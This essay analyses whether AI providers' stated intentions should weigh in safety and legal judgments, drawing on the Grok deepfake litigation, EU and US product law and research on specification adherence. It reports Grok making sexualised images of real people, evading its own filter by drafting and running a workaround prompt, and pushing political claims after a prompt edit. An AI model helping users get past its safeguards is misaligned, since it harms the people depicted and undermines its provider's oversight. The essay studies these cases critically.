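# Whether a provider's stated intent should count in judging whether an AI system is safe

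## What does it mean for a provider's intent to count?

A provider is a company that develops an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Providers publish a good deal about their systems. Their statements may cover what a system is for, how it should behave, how well the finished product matches the design, and what the company will do if the product proves dangerous. Regulators, courts, auditors and buyers encounter these statements when they judge whether a system is safe. How much weight the statements deserve, compared with evidence of what the system does, is disputed in AI governance, and courts have begun to face the question.

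Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clear case. It answers questions and makes and edits images, both as a separate service and inside the social network X. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) dates the announcement that X users could have Grok edit images on the platform to about 29 December 2025. Users were soon giving Grok photographs of real people, including children, and asking it to undress them, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised* reports that the researchers extrapolated these figures to 4.6 million posts from a random sample of 20,000, in which they found 101 such images of children,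 and that they could not tell who had consented.

xAI had forbidden at least some of this. In the acceptable use policy that xAI (2025) brought into effect in January 2025, the company barred users from depicting people "in a pornographic manner" and from sexualising children, and Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that Grok's pictures of minors appeared to break the company's own rules. That version does not mention undressing. A clause against "undressing or nudifying real persons" was there by 12 July 2026, the date of the capture in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), and it appears again in the August terms of SpaceXSI (2026), as xAI now calls itself.

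Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, took the companies behind Grok and X to court in February 2026. They replied that they shared its aims, and they cited their terms. On 6 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok still permitted intimate images of real people without consent. On 9 March Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a man, asked for a video of him undressing, and got a sexualised video of him. (In its reasoning the court treats the letter and the test as falling on the same day; its own statement of facts puts them three days apart.)

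There are two opposing views on whether the ban in the terms should affect the verdict on Grok. One is that only a system's behaviour can show that it is safe, and that a provider's statements at most suggest what to test. The other is that stated intent deserves some weight of its own, because behavioural tests cannot verify every claim on which safety depends. Both views are hard to assess as stated, because "intent" covers several things and "the verdict" covers several decisions.

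### Five things called intent

A system's declared purpose is the use its provider states in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. European Union product law calls this the "intended purpose". Deployers, the people and organisations that use a system in their own work, rely on the declared purpose to learn which uses are allowed. Providers often declare a purpose by ruling out certain uses. For example, SpaceXSI tells customers not to use its service for high-stakes automated decisions about someone's credit, job, housing or medical care.

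The ban on undressing people in images is also a rule for customers. X's safety team described it that way in April 2026, saying that X prohibits "users" from making such images, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Such a rule gives the company grounds to suspend an account but does not change the model. If anything, it suggests that the company foresaw the misuse.

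Intended behaviour is how the provider wants the system to respond, whatever the customer has agreed to. For example, in a November 2026 statement that Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026) carried in Spanish, X said the protections on Grok's image generator are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. The phrase "designed to" makes this a statement of intent, since it describes what the engineers were aiming at. Some providers set out such aims at length in a behaviour specification, a published document on how a model should behave.

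A system prompt expresses a provider's intent more directly. It is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that a developer gives a model ahead of the user's messages, such as to act as a helpful assistant or not to explain how to make weapons. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, grant that these prompts are easy to read and document, and that a record of the changes can show how a developer handled an incident. But the same instruction can have different effects depending on its phrasing, its formatting, the length of the surrounding text and the other safeguards in place. A prompt may not even be good evidence of what the provider wanted. In 2025 xAI reversed a change to Grok's system prompt that had led the model to make false claims of a "white genocide", and described the change as unauthorised.

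An alignment claim is a provider's assertion that a system in fact has the goals or dispositions its makers wanted it to have, such as "Our model does not try to deceive its users." The lawyers' letter of 6 March made a more modest claim, about filters rather than goals, but it also asserted a fact about Grok, and the video that Offlimits obtained was evidence against it. If an engineer sincerely tells a regulator that a filter catches everything, the statement is still false if the filter leaks. A provider can easily be mistaken about what its product is disposed to do. It can hardly be mistaken about the purpose it has in mind for the product, although it can lie about it.

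A safety commitment is a promise about the provider's own future conduct. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a document at a meeting with President Trump. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on assessing their safety practices. A company keeps or breaks such a promise only after signing it, and outsiders can tell which only if the wording is definite enough. In May 2026 X gave the British communications regulator Ofcom a much more definite promise on a different matter. It promised to review within 48 hours at least 85% of the suspected illegal hate and terror content that users report through its UK tool, measured over three months.

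That leaves motive, the reason a provider built a system as it did or left out a safeguard. Companies rarely announce a discreditable motive, so others have to infer it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, attributes Grok's missing guardrails to a pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small is consistent with her reading, but it could also result from neglect, which is a different motive from wanting the images.

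### What outsiders have to go on

Checking a provider's statements requires other evidence, much of which comes from behavioural evaluations. Evaluators give a system questions or staged situations and examine its responses, looking for capabilities such as hacking or for conduct that nobody asked for, such as lying. Nine Reuters reporters ran a simple evaluation of Grok after X announced new curbs. Reuters reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* that the chatbot still produced sexualised images of people in some cases after the reporters warned it that those people did not consent.

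The result of a test depends heavily on how the tester sets it up. In the Dutch case, the companies repeated Offlimits's prompts and reported that Grok's feature on X refused them. The court reasonably found this insufficient to remove its doubts, because a single success counts against a claim that something is impossible, even if a few other attempts are refused. Differences in wording may explain such conflicting results. According to Virginia's complaint, Grok blocked some of the state investigators' requests and then carried out very similar ones in different words. When they asked why it had blocked a request, it named the words that had triggered the filter, drafted a prompt to get around it, and then ran that prompt when they told it to. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test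 results informative outside the settings of the test.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It contains both behavioural evidence and stated intent, all written by the developer. NPR found that developers can give little detail about how they reached their results. Some outside evaluators publish their own reports, which can show how little time they had. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates the biological capabilities of models, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before the public release. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

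Conformity assessment, which comes from product law and predates AI, is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements, usually before the maker may sell it. The maker draws up technical documents, checks the product against the requirements and signs a declaration that it complies. In the EU, the manufacturer of an electric kettle can do all of this itself, but for a pacemaker, an independent body approved by a national authority must also examine the evidence. In both cases, the assessor checks the product against requirements that lawmakers set in advance, given the use that the maker has declared. A product can pass and still be dangerous in ways that lawmakers did not foresee.

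### Four decisions

A regulator or court may have to decide which rules apply to a system, whether anyone may supply it, whether the provider has broken a duty, and how severe the sanction should be. All four questions have come up about Grok within a year, and its provider's intentions have mattered much more to some of them than to others.

When Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January 2026, it could examine the Grok account on X, but gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. That limit depended on the kind of service, regardless of the company's aims. Under some other laws, the declared purpose determines which rules apply. A provider's description of its product can also determine, in practice, what anyone examines. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to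 identify and reduce the risks their services create. X has produced three annual reports under it, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok as a risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The European Commission has yet to finish its own investigation.

The Amsterdam ruling is clear, though provisional, on whether a company may keep supplying the system. The judge noted that both sides wanted the images stopped and turned to whether the companies were doing enough to stop them, without needing to decide whether the companies meant what they said about their aims. The companies argued that the user makes the picture and only "uses Grok as a tool". The court answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. It prohibited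 xAI from generating undressed images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent and barred X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as Grok breaches that prohibition. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls the ruling the first binding injunction from a European court on an AI image generator over such content.

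Whether a provider has broken a duty depends on how the legislature worded it. If the duty is to assess a risk, the company's written opinion of that risk becomes part of the evidence. Ofcom is examining, among other things, how X assessed the risk of illegal content on its platform, and had not reached a conclusion as of October 2026. In one of its reports under the EU act, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Minnesota's ban on undressing tools works differently, as does the EU's, which took effect in December 2026. Minnesota forbids anyone who controls a service from allowing a user to "nudify" an identifiable person with it, so a clause prohibiting this in the terms of service looks like a weak defence. Janine Kimble, an assistant attorney general of Minnesota, made this point in The New Republic's *Trump’s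 DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*, saying that xAI cites its terms yet reports tens of thousands of users creating the images. xAI is challenging the law on free-speech grounds and maintains that its moderation is adequate.

Intent matters again when a court sets the sanction. Virginia and Oregon sued the companies in November 2026, and Virginia is asking for civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each "willful" violation, which makes the company's state of mind relevant. According to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*, the states accuse the company of weakening its safeguards on purpose. X's safety team says the people who made the images deliberately violated its terms. No court has ruled on the allegations. X's terms did not prevent an injunction in Amsterdam, but they could reduce what the company pays in Virginia, because a company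 that forbade the images and tried to block them looks less willful than one that removed a filter knowing what would follow.

In Amsterdam, too, a statement by the companies affected the sanction, and it counted against them. The court backed its order to xAI with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million, and set similar penalties for the companies that run X. It did so because the defendants had maintained their categorical denial even though the facts, and their own admission that nobody could guarantee full compliance, gave cause for concern. The penalty is meant to compel compliance rather than to punish. The judge observed that the companies will never have to pay it if the images really are impossible to make, as they claim.

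## Does the declared purpose decide which rules apply?

Product law usually sorts goods by what they are for. A wrist sensor that a company sells to joggers for pacing their runs is a fitness gadget. If the company sells the same sensor for detecting an irregular heartbeat, the sensor is a medical device, and the company will normally have to satisfy a regulator or an independent body that the device works. A provider's own words therefore influence which rules apply more than they influence almost any other decision about an AI system, and the provider writes those words knowing their legal effect.

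### Purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts heavy duties on providers of systems it classes as "high-risk". They must manage risks, keep technical documents, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

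Article 3(12) of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, including the intended setting and conditions of use. This definition can include a slogan on the company's website but excludes an engineer's private hopes for the product.

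Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a provider may offer a writing assistant only for drafting letters, but a manager may paste twenty CVs into it and ask who deserves an interview.

Purpose matters most in Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under certain existing EU safety laws, or is such a product itself, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product. Many medical devices meet this test. A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes selecting job applicants and judging creditworthiness. Most entries describe systems "intended to be used" in a certain way, so the same model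 is on the list if its provider sells it for ranking job applicants but not if the provider sells it for ranking recipes.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, and gives four ways to qualify. The provider may intend the system to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, spot patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. All four depend on the provider's intention, but a listed system that profiles people, by automatically processing personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk, whatever its provider meant it to do.

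The provider judges for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption. Under Article 6(4) it must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the authorities the assessment if they ask. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but the law firm A&O Shearman reported during the negotiations that both the Council and Parliament had reinstated it. The final law kept the registration but shortened the form, and one of the deleted entries was a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk. The public can still learn that a provider has claimed an exemption, but only an authority can demand the reasoning, which makes a weak self-assessment harder for a journalist or a competitor to notice. The Act provides some deterrent by allowing fines for a provider that misclassifies a system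 to avoid the requirements.

The 2026 amendment also gave providers more say over what counts as a safety component. According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not qualify. But the provider's say is limited, because a system also counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. For example, a lift manufacturer might add AI that closes the doors sooner to save passengers time. The manufacturer can call this a convenience feature, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could crush someone's arm.

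The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most direct answer so far to how far a provider's wording can determine a system's classification. If a provider presents a system, including a general-purpose one, as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or positioning promote the excluded use. For example, banning recruitment in the terms would not be enough if the provider's demonstration video showed a recruiter using the system.

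But a provider could probably exclude recruitment from the intended purpose by doing so clearly, concretely and in all its materials, even if the model ranks applicants well and some customers use it that way. Those customers would be misusing the model, and misuse by definition lies outside the intended purpose. Under the draft, a provider is therefore at more risk from inconsistent statements than from what its model can do. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

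### Objective intent in American device law

In American law, a product's intended purpose can also determine which rules apply. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then has authority over it. The rule for establishing that intention (Code of Federal Regulations, 21 CFR 801.4) refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling.

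"Objective" here means that the FDA infers the intention from evidence that outsiders can examine. Under the rule, this evidence includes labels, advertising, spoken or written statements by the company or its representatives, the product's design, and how it is distributed. A manufacturer cannot avoid regulation by swearing that it never intended medical use if its salespeople tell doctors otherwise.

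It is harder to decide whether a manufacturer's knowledge of other uses should count. An older version of the rule required manufacturers to supply adequate labelling for any other use they knew their device would be put to. Manufacturers objected that doctors may lawfully use an authorised device in ways its label does not mention, and that companies often find out. For example, a surgeon may put a stent that the FDA cleared for the bile duct into an artery. If the manufacturer's knowledge of this were enough to establish a new intended use, the surgeon's decision would give the manufacturer new legal duties.

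In 2021, the FDA removed the labelling sentence from the rule and added that a firm is not taken to intend an unapproved use solely because it knows health care providers are using the device that way. That knowledge can still count alongside other evidence, such as a sales campaign aimed at artery surgeons.

The protection in the 2021 wording covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only their use by health care providers. A general chatbot has usually been through no device procedure, and most people who ask it about their symptoms are patients, so its provider cannot rely on that wording. The provider's knowledge of this use does not necessarily make the chatbot a device, because the rule leaves open how much such knowledge proves when the protection does not apply.

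Congress has also excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle and certain tools that support clinical decisions. The exclusion for decision support covers only software for health professionals, who must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision support, relaxing it in places. For example, it no longer plans to enforce device rules against some software that offers a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But guidance cannot extend an exclusion for professionals' software to a chatbot that diagnoses patients.

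Rules that all depend on purpose can still classify the same product differently. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, considered the AI "scribe", which transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note. They judged that it is not a medical device in the United States, probably is one in the United Kingdom, and possibly is one in the EU. The scribe's declared purpose is paperwork, but to write a summary the model has to interpret clinical information, and the summary may influence the next doctor who reads it.

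### A chatbot that is not for diagnosis

Chatbot providers commonly disclaim medical use. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all barred customers from using their services for medical, legal or other professional advice without appropriate professional input. OpenAI also stated that its services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", and made customers responsible for complying with the law in any medical use.

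On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and said that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Davidson and colleagues found the launch "somewhat at odds" with the disclaimer. The same month Anthropic, whose terms class health care as a high-risk use that needs human oversight, announced Claude for Healthcare. These launches make it harder to maintain that medical questions are incidental to general use. They do not prove that either company is selling diagnosis, since a service can explain a blood test or help with insurance paperwork without diagnosing anyone.

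In a simpler, invented case, a company sells a general chatbot whose terms say it is not intended for diagnosis. A 58-year-old man writes that his chest is tight and his left arm hurts. The chatbot replies that he is probably having a heart attack and tells him to call an ambulance and chew an aspirin. The reply contains a diagnosis and a treatment, and it may save his life.

In the United States, the reply alone would not make the chatbot a medical device. The FDA would have to show what the company intended. The disclaimer would support the company's case, as would advertising that mentions only essays and holiday plans. Training the model on simulated consultations, advertising its medical exam scores, or inviting users to upload their test results would each count against the company. The rule allows the FDA to consider design, but design is ambiguous here because a model can learn a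 good deal of medicine from general training data without anyone intending it to.

The case for the chatbot might be stronger if it reliably kept within its declared purpose. Weissman and colleagues tested something close to this in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 instructions drawn from the FDA's guidance on decision support that does not count as a device, then asked them for advice in medical scenarios. For preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the guidance. For emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's offered support that the FDA associates with a device, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment.

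The researchers found the suggestions clinically appropriate, so their result bears on how the models' output is legally classified, not on whether it was harmful. The models exceeded the limit even though the researchers had explicitly told them what it was. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely. But a sentence in the terms of service, which the model may never see, is unlikely to work better than an explicit instruction.

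In the EU, the invented chatbot would raise two separate questions, whether it is a medical device and whether it is high-risk under the AI Act. Ong and colleagues describe the status of language models under device law as unclear unless they have a clear medical purpose. If the chatbot is a device in class IIa or above under the EU's device rules, it is also high-risk under the AI Act. A disclaimer that keeps it out of device law therefore also keeps it out of this part of the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidelines cannot fully prevent this, because they interpret the AI Act and cannot make something a device under another law.

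The other question is whether the chatbot falls under Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The draft guidelines have more force here. Under them, the Commission could treat triage as part of the chatbot's purpose if the company presents it as a helper for anything and excludes triage only in its terms. It is debatable whether a conversation with one worried man counts as "emergency healthcare patient triage", since the phrase fits a system that sorts arrivals at a hospital much better.

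The answer changes if somebody else declares a medical purpose, such as a start-up that builds the same model into an app and sells it for diagnosing chest pain. Ong and colleagues conclude that an application with a medical purpose would qualify as a medical device. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can also take on the duties of a provider. The start-up cannot then rely on the original company's disclaimer.

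### Why purpose is a sensible place to start

One advantage of letting purpose decide is that the business offering a product for a risky use, here the start-up, must show that the product is fit for that use. The original company may not know how the app words its questions or who its patients are, and is poorly placed to test the app.

In practice, nobody can test a general product for everything people might do with it, so a tester needs a definition of what counts as working. The AI Act accordingly defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. An error rate that is fine for suggesting recipes could be lethal for calculating insulin doses. Ong and colleagues observe that benchmarks may be easier to develop for a narrow clinical use than for a broad one.

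Makers also need to know their duties in advance. If classification depended on how customers used a product, a spreadsheet program would become a medical device when a nurse used it to calculate a dose. Its maker could not have prepared the evidence beforehand, and could not undo the change without monitoring its customers. Classifying by declared purpose avoids this, because the maker knows the purpose before the first sale.

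I find these arguments strong for products with a narrow function.

A tool that only reads chest X-rays has one plausible use, and its instructions, advertising and design will usually reflect that use. A chatbot's provider has far more choice about which purpose to declare, because a chatbot can be used for many things.

### What a disclaimer can buy

A disclaimer that excludes medical use takes almost no effort to write, and it may spare a provider the testing, documentation and outside assessment that a medical product needs. The provider also keeps the business if customers still ask about their symptoms. Those customers may never learn of the exclusion, because users tend not to read terms of service, as Davidson and colleagues point out. In that case, the disclaimer changes the provider's legal position without reducing the patient's risk.

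Ong and colleagues report that developers keep releasing unapproved language-model applications to the public, even though these meet the EU and US criteria for a medical device. This is partly a failure of enforcement, which a better definition would not fix. But an unclear purpose makes enforcement harder, because the regulator has to argue about what the product is before it can assess its safety.

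General-purpose models are also hard to classify by their declared purpose. Ong and colleagues observe that regulators developed their current approaches for AI designed for specific medical decisions, whereas people often use language models for tasks the models were not purposely designed for. A provider could honestly say that its chatbot is for answering questions, but a regulator could learn very little from that about which rules should apply.

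### Can the purpose test be repaired?

An objective test of intent works well when a company contradicts itself. If its terms disclaim diagnosis but its advertisements promote it, the regulator can go by the advertisements. The Commission's draft guidelines would produce much the same result in Europe. Both approaches work less well when a company leaves health out of its marketing and repeats the disclaimer in every document, but still runs a chatbot that millions of people consult about their health. The evidence of intent would then consist mostly of what the company knows and what the chatbot does, and it is uncertain how strong a case that evidence would make.

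Requiring providers to manage the risks of foreseeable misuse seems like a natural remedy, because it makes them answer for what people are likely to do. But the AI Act requires this only for high-risk systems, so a provider is exempt if the exclusions in its disclaimer keep its chatbot out of that class. The exemption applies even when misuse is easy to predict. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that public failures of earlier chatbots have made the problems of new ones readily foreseeable.

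Lawmakers could consider foreseeable uses earlier, when classifying a system. The draft guidelines do this in part for systems that providers present as broadly useful, and the Act's new ban on AI-made intimate images covers some foreseeable outputs as well as intended ones. But extending this approach to every listed use would make nearly every general chatbot high-risk, because someone will foreseeably ask it to rank job applicants, assess a borrower or mark an exam. The category would then no longer help regulators decide where to look first.

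Rules based on capability avoid disputes about what a provider intended. The AI Act already has some for general-purpose models, the trained models on which companies build chatbots and other systems. Tristan Marcelin explains in *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The most capable models count as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, whatever disclaimer the provider attaches. The provider must then test the model, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

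A computing threshold suits dangers that grow with a model's general ability, such as help with a large cyberattack, but it works less well for the man with chest pain. The amount of computing is a crude proxy for ability, and a model below the threshold can still give bad medical advice. If lawmakers instead used the ability to suggest a diagnosis as the trigger, the rules would cover almost every modern language model, including one that a company uses only to write software.

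Actual use may be a better trigger for general chatbots. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, the AI Act already requires it to take into account how widely people use the systems and what harm they have caused, as well as their intended purpose. Regulators could treat individual chatbots similarly. The declared purpose would determine a chatbot's classification at launch, so that the provider knew its duties, and heavy use for another purpose would lead regulators to reconsider it. The provider would then need time to comply. Lawmakers would have to set a somewhat arbitrary threshold and require providers to report usage, because providers hold the figures. OpenAI's figure of 230 million is public only because the company chose to announce it.

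## Why judge a system only by what it does?

A provider's stated purpose can determine which rules apply to a chatbot without determining whether the chatbot is safe. A regulator, auditor or buyer judging its safety will often have several of the provider's statements, such as a system prompt, a behaviour specification and terms that forbid misuse. On the behaviour-only view, none of these should affect the verdict.

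Those who would judge a system only by what it does argue that its maker's good intentions don't help the people it harms. They also argue that outsiders cannot see what a company intends, that anyone can write down a good intention, and that what companies write down is a poor guide to what their systems do. On this view, if assessors give credit for stated intentions, companies will improve their documents instead of their systems. Two identical systems should also get the same verdict, whoever made them.

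Neumann and colleagues came close to this position in their August 2026 response to American proposals for an independent regulator of advanced models. They argued that a safety assessment must at least evaluate a system's outputs. But they still want assessors to see the provider's documents, so they do not hold the strict version, and some of the claims above are too weak to support it.

### Harm without bad intent

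If a chatbot tells a woman with diabetes to take ten times her usual dose of insulin, she is in the same danger whether the company was careless or did its best. The law can often make a company pay for harm it never intended. For harm that has already happened, it seems plainly right to judge a system only by what it did.

A safety verdict is also a forecast, though, and the system may change after the assessment. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, in about a year. An approval given at launch would soon have been out of date. A company's plans are therefore relevant to the forecast, even if its own account of them is weak evidence of what they are.

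The claim about identical systems has the same limit. If two companies offer exact copies of one model, with the same prompt and filters, it would be strange to call one safe and the other dangerous. But the copies may not stay identical for long if only one company tests every update. An assessor will also rarely know that two systems are identical, only that they gave similar answers to her tests.

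### Whose intention was in Grok's prompt?

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other things. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one such question, from a baseball podcast, was about a shortstop's statistics. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. It said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which violated the company's internal policies.

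The incident supports the claim that intent is hard to observe. The prompt expressed somebody's intention, but according to xAI, it was not the company's. CNN reported that the company blamed a "rogue employee" without identifying anyone. Outsiders could see what Grok posted but had to take xAI's word for whose intention was behind it.

xAI's promises afterwards were also hard to check. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company is quoted as saying that the change had bypassed its review process and that it would add checks. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the version of xAI's risk management framework dated 20 August 2025 describes no measures against unauthorised prompt changes. xAI may have introduced such measures and left them out of the document,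 but a reader has no way to tell.

xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reported. This did not prevent the next failure, in July 2025, when Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed a directive it had given the chatbot. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts".

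However, the prompt was informative in the May incident. Someone who had read the new instruction that morning would have expected Grok to take a particular position on a political topic, though perhaps not in answer to a question about baseball. Grok's posts revealed that something was wrong, and the record of the prompt then helped xAI find the cause.

### What the research on prompts found

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh's case against relying on prompts rests on their earlier study, *Prompt Governance?* (2026). In it, they reviewed what researchers claim system prompts and similar standing instructions can achieve. They searched for work from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. After removing duplicates and entries that were not papers, they screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287. They extracted each paper's claims about what such instructions are for and marked whether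 each claim described the instructions as helping or hindering that goal.

They sorted the claims into eight goals. Six concern the system: aligning it with someone's values, making it easy to control, adapting it to a task, improving its performance, keeping it stable and keeping it secure. The other two are writing and maintaining the prompt itself, and auditing it. They found both supportive and critical claims for every goal.

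Several papers report that stating values explicitly makes unsafe outputs less frequent, while others report that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety directives. Some researchers found that ranking instructions by authority helps keep behaviour consistent, but others found models that followed lower-ranked instructions more reliably than higher-ranked ones. Even changing the order of instructions can make outputs less stable.

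The three researchers reviewed claims and did not test any models themselves, so their review gives no rate at which prompts fail. Some of the papers concern models that are now several years old. The researchers also accept that prompts affect behaviour, in different ways. Their evidence supports the conclusion that a prompt is a weak guarantee, but not the stronger conclusion that reading one is a waste of time.

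Even an accurate reading of a prompt may cover only part of the text the model receives. A model's developer can set basic rules, a company that deploys the model can add instructions for its own service, and a customer can add lasting preferences. These parties often cannot see each other's instructions. A regulator who inspects only the developer's prompt could miss an instruction that a bank or clinic has added.

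### Certifying intent

Neumann and colleagues worry most that a regulator could end up certifying intent instead of performance. A provider could submit well-written instructions that satisfy every formal criterion, and the model could fail to follow them. Nobody would notice the failure if the regulator looked mainly at the wording. A dishonest provider could even write a prompt to please the regulator while using additional training to make the model behave differently.

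American rules on federal purchasing show how this might happen. In July 2025 an executive order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lets vendors demonstrate neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance listing four kinds of further information that an agency may request. Neumann and colleagues observe that the guidance mentions system prompts under three of them but not under the fourth, model evaluations, and conclude that it assumes reading the prompt is enough. That seems slightly harsh, because an agency can also ask for evaluations, but the guidance does not clearly require anyone to test whether a disclosed prompt has the effect it describes.

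The wording of a provider's instructions is also a poor basis for judging safety because it can be interpreted in different ways. An instruction to be "truth-seeking" might require a model to cite sources, admit uncertainty or reject a false premise in the question. Two officials could approve the same instruction and expect different behaviour.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models treats prompts more sensibly, because it calls for providers of the most capable models to give their evaluation teams a specification that includes the system prompt. The people who test the model then also know what the provider intended. But the code doesn't require providers to log changes to the prompt or evaluate the model again after a change. After an edit like the one at xAI, the evaluators' copy would be out of date.

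The worry that rewarding documents will lead vendors to improve their documents instead of their models is plausible mainly because documents are much easier to improve. It applies to decisions in which a document can replace a test. If a buyer reads the prompt and still tests the system, the vendor gains little from fine wording.

### Do models follow their makers' specifications?

Behaviour specifications are a fairer test of whether a provider's stated intent predicts what a system does, because they are longer and more considered than most prompts, and some companies use them in training. Several groups have measured how closely models follow them.

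Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpecEval* that, at a minimum, a company's model should satisfy the company's own document when another copy of that model is the judge. They divided documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to generate 20 test prompts for each. Anthropic's model satisfied its company's document about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

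The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of passes and failures, so these are not everyday failure rates. Google's score is especially doubtful because the document was a set of rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether the rules still apply to the company's models.

Harder cases produced more failures. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The model can either follow the instruction or be honest about the uncertainty.

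The researchers then used three AI models as judges to check five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models passed 76% of the time and all five failed 1.1% of the time. In a sample of requests on which OpenAI's models had disagreed strongly with each other, all five passed only 18% of the time and all five failed 5.1% of the time. These failures include answers that the judges called ambiguous.

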